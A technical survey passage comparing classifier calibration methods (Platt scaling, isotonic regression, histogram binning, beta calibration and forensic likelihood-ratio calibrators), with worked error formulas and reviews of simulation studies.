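Suppose the classes are balanced, negatives have mean 0 and variance 1, and positives have mean 1 and variance 4. Then a = 3/8, b = 1/4 and c ≈ −0.82. The parabola has its lowest point at s = −b/(2a) = −1/3, where the true probability is 30%. Below that point, the probability rises as the score falls, reaching 86% at a score of −3. About 31% of all cases score below −1/3.

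As its calibration set grows, isotonic regression converges to the best non-decreasing approximation of the true map. In this example, that approximation assigns 37% to every score below about 0.58 and matches the true map above that. About 4.5% of cases score below −2, and they are assigned 37% even though three quarters of them are positive. Isotonic regression's root-mean-square error settles near 0.095. Histogram binning has no ordering constraint, so with enough labels it can recover both the falling and rising parts of the map.

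A logistic regression with the squared log-odds as an extra feature can also fit a curve that changes direction. Berta and colleagues tested this "quadratic scaling" on classifier outputs for 104 binary data sets. It performed about as well as the one- and two-parameter versions on the smaller calibration sets and better on the larger ones. An extra parameter would produce this pattern if it removed some bias and added a little variance.

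### A worked comparison

The calculation is simplest when scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and already calibrated, so that c*(s) = s. Histogram binning with B equal-mass bins then has bins of width 1/B. Each bin returns one number, but the true probabilities inside it are uniformly distributed over a range of width 1/B. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, so the bias adds 1/(12B²) to the mean squared error.

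Each bin also has to estimate its share of positives from n/B labels. An estimate from m labels has variance p(1−p)/m, and the average of p(1−p) over the whole scale is 1/6. The variance therefore adds B/(6n), and in total

mean squared error ≈ 1/(12B²) + B/(6n).

More bins reduce the first term and increase the second. Their sum is lowest with B = n^(1/3) bins, where the error is n^(−2/3)/4. With 1,000 labels this means 10 bins and an error of 0.0025, or about five percentage points for a typical prediction. Using 7 or 15 bins instead raises the error only to about 0.0029.

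Platt scaling on log-odds has no bias in this example. The usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives it a variance of about 0.32/n, with 0.20/n from the intercept β and 0.12/n from the slope α. With 1,000 labels the error is 0.0003, roughly an eighth of the error of binning. Beta calibration has a third parameter, which raises the variance to about 0.42/n, or 0.0004 with 1,000 labels. For isotonic regression, the classical large-sample formula gives an error of about 0.19·n^(−2/3), or 0.0019 with 1,000 labels. This is a little lower than the error of the best binning, and isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

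Real maps rarely fit Platt's formula exactly. Let b be the root-mean-square gap between the true map and the closest Platt curve. The error of Platt scaling is then about b² + 0.32/n. If the true map is close enough to the diagonal that the binning error stays near n^(−2/3)/4, binning has the lower error once

b > √(n^(−2/3)/4 − 0.32/n).

| Labels | Best number of bins | Error of binning | Variance of Platt scaling | Bias b at which they tie |
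|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.047 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | 0.024 |
| 125,000 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 | 0.010 |

With 1,000 labels, Platt's curve can be wrong by almost five percentage points on average and still match the best binning, but with 125,000 labels an average error of one point makes it worse than the best binning.

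In this example, Platt scaling on probabilities has a bias of 0.031. Its error is lower than that of histogram binning on small samples and higher on large ones. At 1,000 labels its error is about 0.00125, half that of binning. The two methods tie at about 3,800 labels, and at 8,000 the error is about 0.00098 for Platt scaling and 0.0006 for binning. Platt scaling on log-odds has a lower error than either at every size, because its formula can match the true calibration curve exactly in this example.

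### Rare positives and steep maps

Equal-mass binning and isotonic regression use only the order of the scores, so the calculation above applies to any continuous score distribution if each score is replaced by its rank. The result depends on how fast the true probability changes from one rank to the next.

In the earlier example with density 2s among positives, 2(1−s) among negatives and a base rate of 10%, the top tenth of cases have scores from 0.75 to 1 and true probabilities from 25% to 100%. With ten equal-mass bins, one bin covers this whole range and assigns 44% to every case in it. That bin alone adds about 0.003 to the mean squared error, more than the total error of binning in the balanced case with 1,000 labels. Platt scaling on log-odds remains exact because a lower base rate changes only β.

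### How fast the error falls

The n^(1/3) rule holds well beyond the uniform example. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove it for continuous scores and any non-decreasing map that changes by at most K times the change in rank. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of equal-mass binning is at most

(4B/n)·ln(4B/δ) + 8K²/B².

Apart from the logarithm, the bound's two terms have the same form as those in the worked example, and balancing them again gives about n^(1/3) bins and an error that falls like n^(−2/3). The bound is of little use for predicting the size of the error. For the uniform example with 1,000 labels, 10 bins and δ = 0.1, it is 0.32, more than a hundred times the true value. The second term can also be very large, since K is 1 in the uniform example but 45 in the example with rare positives.

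Sun and colleagues checked the exponents in a simulation with normal scores and up to 10 million labels. The best number of bins grew like n^(1/3), and the error changed little near the optimum. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) had already recommended n^(1/3) bins, based on the theory of histogram classifiers with fixed-size bins. It only conjectured that equal-mass bins would do about as well.

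When the true map rises steadily, the error of isotonic regression falls with the same exponent as that of histogram binning. The proof in *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) approximates the rising function by constant pieces, whose number grows like n^(1/3), as the best number of bins does. If the true map is a staircase with k steps, the error falls much faster, at about (k/n)·ln(n/k), according to *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs* (2018). The review *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) shows that isotonic regression matches, up to a logarithmic factor, an ideal estimator given the location of every step in advance. A small decision tree produces a staircase map because it gives only as many different scores as it has leaves. These results assume a single noise variance, but the variance of a 0-or-1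 label changes with the score, so the constants do not carry over directly to calibration.

When Platt's formula is right, the error falls like 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many labels. Binning needs 2.8 times as many, as does isotonic regression on a steadily rising map. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt's formula can be right for linear classifiers with many features. Under the paper's conditions, Platt scaling converges to the best possible predictor of its kind as the held-out set grows. Vovk and colleagues argue that the best calibration curve is quite often far from a sigmoid, and that with a very large calibration set a user could have learned its real shape. The two positions are compatible because they concern different classifiers.

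If only the base rate changes, the user can correct the old calibrator by estimating one number, the new share of positives. This takes far fewer new labels than fitting a new calibrator. Sun and colleagues simulated a classifier with 1,000 labels from a balanced population and 100 from a population with 10% positives. The mean squared error was 0.051 for binning fitted on the 100 new labels alone, 0.019 for the old calibrator used unchanged, and 0.0034 for the old calibrator with a corrected base rate.

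### Scaling-binning and its sample needs

Histogram binning needs many labels because it estimates each bin's probability from only the labels in that bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many labels different methods need to reduce the calibration error to a target ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a Platt-type fit needs 1/ε² labels if some curve in its family is accurate enough. Histogram binning needs B/ε², where B is the number of bins. Scaling-binning, which replaces the fitted curve with its average within each bin, needs B + 1/ε². For a target of 0.05 and 100 bins, the three expressions equal 400, 40,000 and 500.

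Scaling-binning needs fewer labels than histogram binning because it averages the fitted values in each bin, which vary less than the 0 and 1 labels that histogram binning averages. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 labelled images for recalibration and 100 bins per class. Scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error. However, their theorem's bound on its squared calibration error includes twice the squared error of the best curve in the family used for fitting, and more labels do not remove this term.

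Kumar and colleagues argue for binning even an accurate curve because nobody can verify the calibration of a continuous output without assumptions about the map. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the error measured in bins is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the output is too high for half of the cases and too low for the other half, so the errors cancel.

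### Guarantees without assumptions about the map

The convergence rates above need the map to be smooth or rising. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove a guarantee for equal-mass binning that needs neither. It requires only that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. With probability at least 1 − α, the output of every bin is within ε of the true share of positives in that bin, where

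ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. With 1,000 labels, 5 bins and α = 0.1, ε is about 0.11. With 10 bins it rises to 0.16.

Earlier proofs split the calibration set, using one half to place the bin edges and the other to estimate the share of positives in each bin, because using the same labels for both might bias the estimates. Gupta and Ramdas showed that the split is unnecessary. Once the edge scores are fixed, the cases between two edges behave like independent draws from that range. Their version of histogram binning leaves out only the cases on the edges when estimating the shares.

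They suggest numbers of bins that strike a balance between a small ε and fine-grained predictions. These are lower than n^(1/3):

| Labels | Suggested bins | Guaranteed ε (α = 0.1) | n^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.12 or less | 10 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.08 or less | 17 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 or less | 27 |

The n^(1/3) rule minimises the average error, including the error from grouping different cases together. The guarantee concerns the worst bin and excludes this grouping error, so a constant predictor, with one bin for all cases, would satisfy it with very few labels.

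Gupta and Ramdas tested the guarantee on 30,000 records of credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records, applied Platt scaling with another 5,000 and used the rest for calibration and testing, with 100 random draws. With 10 bins, about 500 labels were enough for the output to be within 10 percentage points of the true share for 90% of predictions, compared with the 1,500 required by the theorem.

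With 1,000 labels, scaling-binning did better than histogram binning, both for typical predictions and for the worst bin. With 7,000 labels, histogram binning did better. In the 1,000-label comparison, scaling-binning had another 5,000 labels for its Platt curve, but a second run with only 1,000 labels for the curve gave very similar results. Isotonic regression did well on typical predictions in the main experiment but badly on its worst block, because some of its blocks contained few cases.

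Platt scaling and beta calibration cannot have a guarantee of this kind. Gupta and Ramdas cite an earlier proof that a calibrator with a useful guarantee for every distribution must produce a discrete set of outputs. A smooth curve can still be more accurate on a particular classifier, and in the uniform example it is about eight times as accurate at 1,000 labels. But its accuracy depends on a property of the map that the user cannot fully check from a finite sample.

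### Why no calibrator is best for every map

No calibrator that learns from a finite set of labels can be best for every true map from scores to probabilities. A calibrator that ignores the labels and returns every score unchanged has no error at any sample size if the classifier is already perfectly calibrated. Any other fixed curve likewise has no error when it is the true map. A method that was best for every map would need zero error on all of them, which is impossible because the same labels could have come from many different maps.

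In the worked comparison, Platt scaling's bias term b is a fixed positive number for any map outside Platt's family, while the error of binning goes to 0, so binning has the lower error beyond some number of labels. But for any given number of labels above a handful, some maps are close enough to Platt's family that Platt scaling has the lower error. Neither isotonic regression nor histogram binning is always better than the other. Isotonic regression has the lower error when the map has a few steps at unknown places, and histogram binning does when the map decreases over part of the score range and there are enough labels.

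The argument still allows for a method that is close to the best on most maps, and Berta and colleagues tried to build one for the multi-class case. Their method penalises the extra parameters of a flexible formula, and the penalty weakens as the calibration set grows, so the fit stays simple with few labels and becomes more detailed with many. A user can also fit several calibrators and compare them on held-out cases, although this uses up labels and adds some error from choosing wrongly.

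The comparison also depends on the error measure. Squared error includes the 1/(12B²) lost when binning gives all the cases in a bin the same prediction, but a measure of calibration alone leaves it out.

Theory also cannot determine the typical size of b for real classifiers, and the choice between a smooth curve and a step function depends mostly on that size. If b rarely exceeded 0.02, Platt scaling on log-odds would usually have the lower error for users with fewer than about 14,000 labels. If b were often 0.05, that limit would be below 1,000 labels.

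## Simulations that vary the shape of the true calibration map

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true calibration map and draws the labels from it. If the map assigns 60% to a score of 0.7, each case with that score has a 60% chance of being labeled positive. The researcher can then calculate the calibrator's exact error at every score, which is impossible with real data. The researcher can also separate bias from variance by repeatedly drawing new labels for the same scores and refitting the calibrator, which a user with a single calibration set cannot do.

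### Five maps and 10,000 scores

Aavola (2025), in *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, compared five calibrators on five maps. The scores were 10,000 numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1. For each map, Aavola drew 100 sets of labels and fitted every calibrator to each set. None of the maps ever falls as the score rises:

- Smooth is a gentle S-shape, s³/(s³ + (1−s)³). Its log-odds are three times the log-odds of the score.
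- Steep is a logistic curve that climbs from about 8% to 92% between scores of 0.45 and 0.55.
- Plateau is flat near 2%, 50% and 98%, with smooth ramps between the flat parts.
- Random42 and Random63 are irregular staircases from a random algorithm.

Smooth and Steep also have a floor of 0.1% and a ceiling of 99.9%.

Platt scaling used the raw score as its input. Histogram binning used 15 equal-width bins, which held about 667 cases each because the scores were evenly spread. Aavola merged the Venn–Abers probabilities p₀ and p₁ by taking their midpoint instead of using either formula from Vovk and Petej. Isotonic regression used Platt's smoothed targets in place of the labels, which makes almost no difference with thousands of cases in each class.

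The table gives the errors as Aavola describes them, averaged over the 100 draws. The bottom row gives the ends of the colour scale on which Aavola plotted each calibrator's mean errors. These figures roughly indicate the largest mean error, not the overall error.

| Map | Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers | 15 equal-width bins | Beta calibration | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Mostly under 0.01 | Too high at the low end of each bin, too low at the high end | Almost none | Small, in alternating bands |
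| Steep | Slightly too high just before the climb, too low just after | Sharp spikes around the climb | Too low before the climb, too high after | As for beta, but larger |
| Plateau | Slightly too high where a plateau begins, too low where it ends | Large where a bin straddles a ramp | Too low on the plateaus, too high on the ramps | Too low on the outer plateaus, too high on the middle one and the ramps |
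| Random staircases | Thin alternating stripes at the steps | Steps inside a bin disappear | Broad stretches too high or too low | Broad stretches too high or too low |
| Ends of the scale | ±0.029 | ±0.165 | ±0.196 | ±0.221 |

### Why the errors fall where they do

Beta calibration did best on the Smooth map because its formula with a = b = 3 is almost identical to that map. Platt scaling on log-odds would match it too, but Aavola did not test that version. The best possible Platt curve on the raw score has a slope of about 13 and is off by up to 1.5 percentage points on this map, however many labels the user collects.

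The Smooth map is also a counterexample to a theorem in Sinaga and Nair (2025). *Calibration Meets Reality* states that the fitted Platt parameters converge to the true ones whenever the true probability strictly increases with the score, but the proof also assumes that the true map is a logistic curve. The Smooth map strictly increases but is not logistic in the raw score, so it has no true Platt parameters. The paper's synthetic experiments vary the classifier's input features, with and without noise, and compare only Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

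The Plateau map is far from any smooth formula, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the true probability is 2% for the lowest third of scores, 50% for the middle third and 98% for the top third. With unlimited labels, the best Platt curve reaches 82% at the upper edge of the middle third, 32 points too high, and the best beta curve is 29 points too high there. Aavola's map has ramps instead of vertical jumps, so the gaps are smaller. The ends of the two colour scales differ by a similar proportion.

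Isotonic regression fits the positions of its steps to the labels, so on a plateau it averages over a very large number of cases and errs mainly where the map changes quickly. Venn–Abers prediction gave nearly the same results, as expected with so many labels.

On a rising map, a bin's single output is too high for the lowest scores in the bin and too low for the highest. In the middle bin of the Smooth map, the true probability runs from 40% to 60%, so an output of 50% is 10 points off at either edge. The n^(1/3) rule gives about 22 bins for 10,000 labels, which would reduce the largest gap to about 7 points.

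Aavola also plotted the range that contained 90% of the outputs at each score. This range was almost too narrow to see for Platt scaling on every map, and very narrow for beta calibration. It was wider for isotonic regression, particularly around jumps, and wider still for the bins on the Steep map. At a true probability of 50%, a bin of 667 labels has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

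When a method's estimates fall in a narrow range around the wrong value, the error is the same nearly every time. On long stretches of the Plateau and staircase maps, Platt scaling and beta calibration erred in the same direction in nearly all of the 100 draws. This matters most when an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other, for example when a doctor withholds a test because the predicted risk is too low.

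### Doubts about the Steep map

Aavola reports Platt scaling's largest errors on the Steep map, but this result does not agree with the map's formula. The map is a logistic curve in the score, so Platt scaling on the score should follow it closely. The floor and ceiling disturb the fit a little. About one case in a thousand at the bottom of the scale is positive, and log loss penalises these cases heavily, which lowers the best slope from 50 to about 43. Even so, the fitted curve stays within 4 percentage points of the map.

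The error shown for the bins is too small to match the printed formula. Under that formula, the true probability rises from 16% to 84% across the middle bin, so an output of 50% is off by 34 points at the bin's edges, about twice the maximum on the colour scale. The simulated curve may have differed from the formula, or the colour scale may leave out the largest errors.

Some of the reported error directions are also doubtful. A curve that climbs too gradually is too high before the climb and too low after it, but Aavola describes the reverse for both Platt scaling and beta calibration. On a plateau, isotonic regression should be slightly low at the start and high at the end, because it can follow random fluctuations upwards but not downwards, but Aavola again describes the reverse. The locations of the errors are more reliable than their signs. The Steep map is weak evidence against Platt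 scaling.

### What favours isotonic regression

Averaging the errors over 100 draws removes most of the variance, which is isotonic regression's main weakness. On the Smooth map, the classical large-sample formula gives isotonic regression a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 percentage points in a single draw. Platt scaling on the raw score has an error of about 0.9 points, including its bias. A user with one calibration set would therefore do better with Platt scaling on this map, although isotonic regression looks far better on the colour scales.

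By the formulas in the previous section, with 10,000 labels isotonic regression has a lower error than Platt scaling once the best Platt curve is off by about 2 points. With 500 labels, the curve has to be off by almost 5 points. Aavola tested only 10,000 labels.

The choice of maps also helps isotonic regression. Plateau and the two staircases lie outside the Platt and beta families, and none of the maps decreases anywhere, which is the only shape isotonic regression cannot fit. Aavola chose the maps to be varied and challenging, so the number of maps on which a method does well does not estimate how often it would do well on real classifiers.

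The evenly spread scores give every part of the map plenty of labels, which helps both isotonic regression and histogram binning. The fixed number of bins hurts histogram binning, and the raw-score input hurts Platt scaling. Aavola concludes that no method was best on every map and that the choice should depend on the map's expected shape and on which errors the user can tolerate.

### Distorting known probabilities

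A simulation can also start with the true probabilities and distort them to produce the scores. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Uncertainty to Precision* with 2,000 cases at a time, whose true probabilities lay mostly between about 30% and 75%.

The simulations distorted the true probabilities in two ways. One raised each probability to a power α, so a true probability of 0.5 became a score of 0.125 with α = 3 and 0.79 with α = 1/3. The other multiplied the log-odds by γ, so a true probability of 0.6 became 0.77 with γ = 3, as it would for an overconfident classifier, and 0.53 with γ = 1/3. Each setting had 200 generated data sets.

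They then applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration and local regression, which estimates the probability at a score from the labels of the nearest cases. In the example with γ = 3, every method brought the scores closer to the true probabilities, on the calibration cases and on new ones. The γ distortion favors beta calibration, which can undo it exactly with a = b = 1/γ. All these distortions are smooth and increasing, so they do not test the methods on awkward shapes like the Plateau map.

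Fernandes Machado and colleagues also report a small loss of AUC on new cases after recalibration. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A rising Platt or beta curve keeps the cases in order, so it cannot have caused the loss. Isotonic regression could have caused it by creating ties between cases, and local regression could have caused it by changing their order, because its curve may fall in places.

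### The distribution of the recalibrated probabilities

In *Post-Calibration Techniques* (Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2024), the same group then asked whether recalibrated probabilities have the right distribution. If 10% of cases have a true risk below 5%, for example, about 10% of the predictions should be below 5% too. The group used XGBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many small decision trees.

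The simulations covered 16 scenarios with known true probabilities, combining four ways of generating the data with 0, 10, 50 or 100 irrelevant variables. Each scenario had 100 replications, with 10,000 cases each for training, model selection, calibration and testing.

They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predicted probability and a smoothed curve of the observed share of positives. They compared the distributions of the predictions and the true probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

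The table gives average results on the test cases for the scenarios without irrelevant variables, taken from *Extreme Gradient Boosting*, a chapter of the paper's online appendix. Each cell lists the ICI, then the KL divergence. The "best-ranking" model had the highest AUC on the validation cases, and the group picked the "poorly calibrated" model for its high ICI.

| Model and data | Original scores | Platt scaling | Beta calibration | Isotonic regression |
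|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ranking, two predictors | 0.011 / 0.051 | 0.017 / 0.131 | 0.011 / 0.051 | 0.012 / 0.304 |
| Best-ranking, fewer positives | 0.010 / 0.029 | 0.038 / 0.783 | 0.009 / 0.027 | 0.009 / 0.214 |
| Best-ranking, ten predictors | 0.010 / 0.012 | 0.012 / 0.041 | 0.010 / 0.013 | 0.011 / 0.268 |
| Best-ranking, nonlinear | 0.011 / 0.039 | 0.016 / 0.130 | 0.011 / 0.035 | 0.011 / 0.294 |
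| Poorly calibrated, two predictors | 0.062 / 0.158 | 0.018 / 0.199 | 0.013 / 0.080 | 0.011 / 0.348 |
| Poorly calibrated, fewer positives | 0.048 / 0.128 | 0.050 / 0.845 | 0.009 / 0.046 | 0.009 / 0.237 |
| Poorly calibrated, ten predictors | 0.105 / 0.631 | 0.014 / 0.268 | 0.011 / 0.174 | 0.011 / 0.376 |
| Poorly calibrated, nonlinear | 0.073 / 0.199 | 0.019 / 0.249 | 0.011 / 0.113 | 0.012 / 0.360 |

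The group's code added a random number between 0 and 0.01 to each score before computing the ICI, so ICI differences of a few thousandths mean little.

The best-ranking models were already well calibrated, and Platt scaling made them worse on both measures, especially when positives were rarer. The group fitted the logistic curve to the raw scores, which in the previous section's uniform example turned a score of 0 into a probability of 7%. When positives are rare, many cases belong near 0, and such a curve moves them away from it.

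Isotonic regression kept the ICI as low as beta calibration did, but its KL divergence was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every row. The likely cause is that it fits a step function, which groups the predictions at a limited number of values with gaps between them. This grouping barely affects the Brier score, which was 0.201 both before and after isotonic regression for the best-ranking model with two predictors. But it matters to a user who needs to count the cases with a risk above 20%, or pick the 100 riskiest cases from a block of 300 with the same probability.

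Beta calibration left the best-ranking models almost unchanged and lowered the KL divergence of all four poorly calibrated models. Platt scaling and isotonic regression lowered it for only one of those four, the model with the largest original divergence (0.807), which was fitted to the two-predictor data with 100 irrelevant variables added. Beta calibration reduced that model's divergence to 0.086, isotonic regression to 0.343 and Platt scaling to 0.444.

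Charpentier and colleagues conclude that Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration can all improve calibration while increasing the divergence. Their results strongly support this for Platt scaling and isotonic regression. For beta calibration, the increases are small and occur mainly where the original scores already had almost the right distribution, for example from 0.009 to 0.025.

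### What the distribution can and cannot reveal

A related paper by the group, *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024), goes further and argues that calibration is meaningful only when the scores have the same distribution as the true probabilities. In simulations with decision trees, choosing the model by KL divergence gave scores with nearly that distribution and little loss of predictive performance.

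The requirement is too strict for judging a calibrator, because a calibrator cannot add information that the score lacks. When the score is missing relevant information, correctly calibrated probabilities have a narrower distribution than the true probabilities.

The smallest XGBoost models, with two rounds of tree-building, show this effect. On the two-predictor data, every calibrator cut the ICI from 0.115 to about 0.012, but KL divergence rose slightly, from 1.88 to 2.04. No function of such coarse scores could have recovered the true distribution.

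A matching distribution also does not guarantee good predictions. Randomly shuffling the true probabilities among the cases would not change their distribution, so the KL divergence would be 0, but the predictions would be useless. The KL divergence is informative mainly when two calibrators start from the same scores and reach about the same Brier score, as beta calibration and isotonic regression did here.

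The true distribution is unknown outside simulations. The real-data example in *Recalibration*, another chapter of the group's online material, replaces it with a beta distribution whose parameters the user has to specify, so the measured divergence depends on that assumption as well as on the calibrator.

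## Simulations that vary the score distributions and the number of labels

Forensic scientists often have to calibrate scores with very few labels. In *Biometric Score Calibration for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ali describes software that compares a specimen of unknown origin, such as a face on security footage or a fingermark from a crime scene, with one from a suspect and gives the pair a score. Positives are pairs from the same source, and negatives are pairs from different sources. The scientist converts the score into the likelihood ratio L(s) and leaves the base-rate odds, which depend on the other evidence in the case, to the court. Platt scaling and isotonic regression perform the same task, except that the odds they estimate include the base-rate odds as a constant factor.

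Wang and Hughes (2021) report in *System performance as a function of calibration methods, sample size and sampling* that many studies of forensic voice comparison use only 20 speakers in each data set. With one pair of recordings each, 20 speakers provide 20 same-speaker scores, and the results depend heavily on who the speakers are. In *The effect of speaker sampling in likelihood ratio based forensic voice comparison*, Wang reassigned speakers at random and scored the system on the sound "um". The error measure ranged from 0.32 to 1.33, where a system that gives no information has a value of 1. Most of that variation came from the choice of test speakers. Simulations can separate the effect of speaker choice from the quality of the calibrator.

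### A log loss for likelihood ratios

The usual error measure in this field is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. If Λ is the likelihood ratio that a calibrator outputs for a pair, then

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/Λ) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + Λ) over different-source pairs].

At a base rate of one half, a likelihood ratio of Λ corresponds to a same-source probability of p = Λ/(1 + Λ). The log loss is then −ln p = ln(1 + 1/Λ) for a same-source pair and −ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + Λ) for a different-source pair. Cllr is therefore log loss divided by ln 2, with each class given half the weight however many pairs it has. A system that outputs Λ = 1 for every pair has a Cllr of 1, or a log loss of 0.69.

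When Λ = 9, the penalty is 0.15 for a same-source pair and 3.32 for a different-source pair. A same-source pair with Λ = 0 makes Cllr infinite. Like log loss, Cllr is a proper score, so the true likelihood ratios give the lowest Cllr on average.

### Why the spread depends on the score

The simulations in *Sampling variability in forensic likelihood-ratio computation* (Ali et al., 2015) varied the shapes of the two score distributions, the sizes of the training sets, and the score to be converted. The likelihood ratio for a given score could change considerably from one training set to the next, particularly when the sets were small. The same method could also behave very differently when the distribution shapes or the score changed.

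The number of cases available for estimating a density depends on the score. Suppose that same-source scores are normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, that the training set has 50 of them, and that a method estimates the density at a score from the cases within 0.25 of it. At a score of 2, there are about 10 such cases on average. At a score of 0, there are 1.4 on average, and in about a quarter of training sets there are none, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.

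Logistic regression, the forensic name for Platt scaling on the raw score, uses every case to set its two parameters, so it has no such gaps. Wang and Hughes describe an earlier comparison, at three training sizes, of logistic regression, isotonic regression and kernel density estimation, which smooths the scores of each class into a curve and divides one curve by the other. Logistic regression varied the least when the training set was large.

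### Skewed scores from 20 to 100 speakers

Wang and Hughes took their score distributions from real recordings of "um" by 90 speakers of southern British English. Same-speaker scores had a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 6.6, while different-speaker scores had a mean of −78 and a standard deviation of 56.6. Both distributions had a longer tail towards low scores.

They drew skewed scores with these parameters for 20 to 100 speakers in steps of 10, with 100 draws at each size. Each draw had a calibration set and a test set of the same size. A set had 20 same-speaker and 380 different-speaker scores for 20 speakers, rising to 100 and 9,900 for 100 speakers.

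They tested logistic regression and three methods designed to be cautious when data are scarce. Regularised logistic regression adds a fixed amount of artificial evidence that the score is uninformative, which pulls likelihood ratios towards 1. The Bayesian model fits a t distribution to each class, with wider tails when there are fewer cases. The empirical lower and upper bound (ELUB) method limits the likelihood ratios to a range the training set can support.

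| Calibrator | Mean Cllr | Range of Cllr over 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.37 to 0.38 at every size | 0.27 with 20 speakers, 0.06 with 100 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.54 with 20 speakers, 0.41 with 100 | About 0.1 or less |
| Bayesian model | 0.54 to 0.56 at every size | About 0.1 or less |
| ELUB | 0.65 to 0.66 at every size | 0.59 with 20 speakers, 0.37 with 30, 0.43 with 40 |

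Logistic regression had the lowest mean cost at every sample size. Wang and Hughes recommend it for more than 40 speakers, but for small samples they recommend the regularised and Bayesian methods, because the results of those methods varied less. They argue that experts should prioritise reducing uncertainty over minimising cost.

The results only weakly support that advice. If the range for logistic regression with 20 speakers was roughly symmetric around its mean, its worst draw had a Cllr of about 0.51, which is still better than the average draw of either recommended method. Part of the range also comes from the test sets, which had only 20 same-speaker scores, so Cllr would vary even with a perfect calibrator. The advice makes more sense for a laboratory worried about a single very misleading likelihood ratio, which an average such as Cllr can hide.

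The regularised method improved with more speakers because the artificial evidence stayed the same size while the real evidence grew. The Bayesian model did not improve, probably because it assumes both classes have the same spread, which gives it a large bias. For normal scores with these means and standard deviations, that assumption alone produces a Cllr of about 0.5 to 0.6, depending on how the model pools the two spreads.

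Wang and Hughes used only one degree of skew. Their results show that a two-parameter curve can work with 20 positives and skewed scores, but they did not compare it with isotonic regression or binning.

### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

*Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2024) compares logistic regression with isotonic regression and a new method. The new method relies on the fact that a system is perfectly calibrated if the logarithms of its likelihood ratios are normal in both classes with the same variance σ², and their means are +σ²/2 for same-source pairs and −σ²/2 for different-source pairs. The value of σ then determines the system's Cllr, which is 0.85 for σ = 1, 0.52 for σ = 2, 0.24 for σ = 3 and 0.09 for σ = 4.

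The method works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary calibrator, such as logistic regression, to the training scores and compute its Cllr.
2. Find the σ of the perfectly calibrated system with the same Cllr.
3. Rank all the training scores together, giving the two classes equal total weight.
4. Send each score to the log likelihood ratio at the same percentile of the perfect system.

With σ = 3, for example, a score at the 75th percentile gets a log likelihood ratio of about 4.5, or a likelihood ratio of about 90. Morrison also tried estimating σ from a kernel density estimate or from the equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal.

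Like isotonic regression, the method uses only the order of the scores, but it estimates a single shape parameter from the labels. It is correct in the long run if some increasing transformation would make the scores normal with equal variance in both classes. This condition is weaker than the one for Platt scaling.

Morrison tested the methods on two synthetic and two real sets of scores. In the first synthetic set, both classes were normal with a standard deviation of 3 and means of −4.5 and 4.5. In the second, the different-source scores were normal and the same-source scores were skewed and much less spread out. Each synthetic training set had 100 same-source and 4,950 different-source scores, and the test sets were the same size. The real scores came from a voice comparison system (111 same-source and 9,719 different-source scores) and from comparisons of glass fragments (320 and 51,040).

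| Scores | True likelihood ratios | Bi-Gaussianized | Logistic regression | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance | 0.212 | 0.213 to 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| Normal and skewed | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Voices | Unknown | 0.171 to 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| Glass | Unknown | 0.005 to 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The entries are Cllr values on test scores. Isotonic regression was worst on the normal scores, 0.007 behind logistic regression, and best on the voices, by 0.004. These differences are too small to rank the methods. In the second row, logistic regression beat the true likelihood ratios by 0.004. No calibrator can do that on average, so a difference of that size can come from chance.

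Isotonic regression showed clear signs of overfitting. On the normal training scores, its Cllr was 0.231, better than the 0.251 of the true likelihood ratios, but it was the worst method on the test scores.

### A thousand training sets

A second experiment removed most of the effect of chance from the comparison. Morrison drew 1,000 training sets of 100 sources each from the equal-variance normal distributions, and another 1,000 sets of 50 sources each. Each 50-source set had 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source scores. Morrison tested every calibrator on the same 20,000 scores, for which the true likelihood ratios have a Cllr of 0.241.

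Isotonic regression had the highest costs at both sizes. Logistic regression had a slightly lower median than the new method, as theory predicts when its formula is exactly right. But it had more extreme outliers, probably because some small training sets have very little overlap between the classes, which makes the fitted curve too steep. The version of bi-Gaussianized calibration based on kernel density estimates had the mildest outliers, but it took 131 seconds to process 1,000 training sets, compared with 3.3 seconds for logistic regression.

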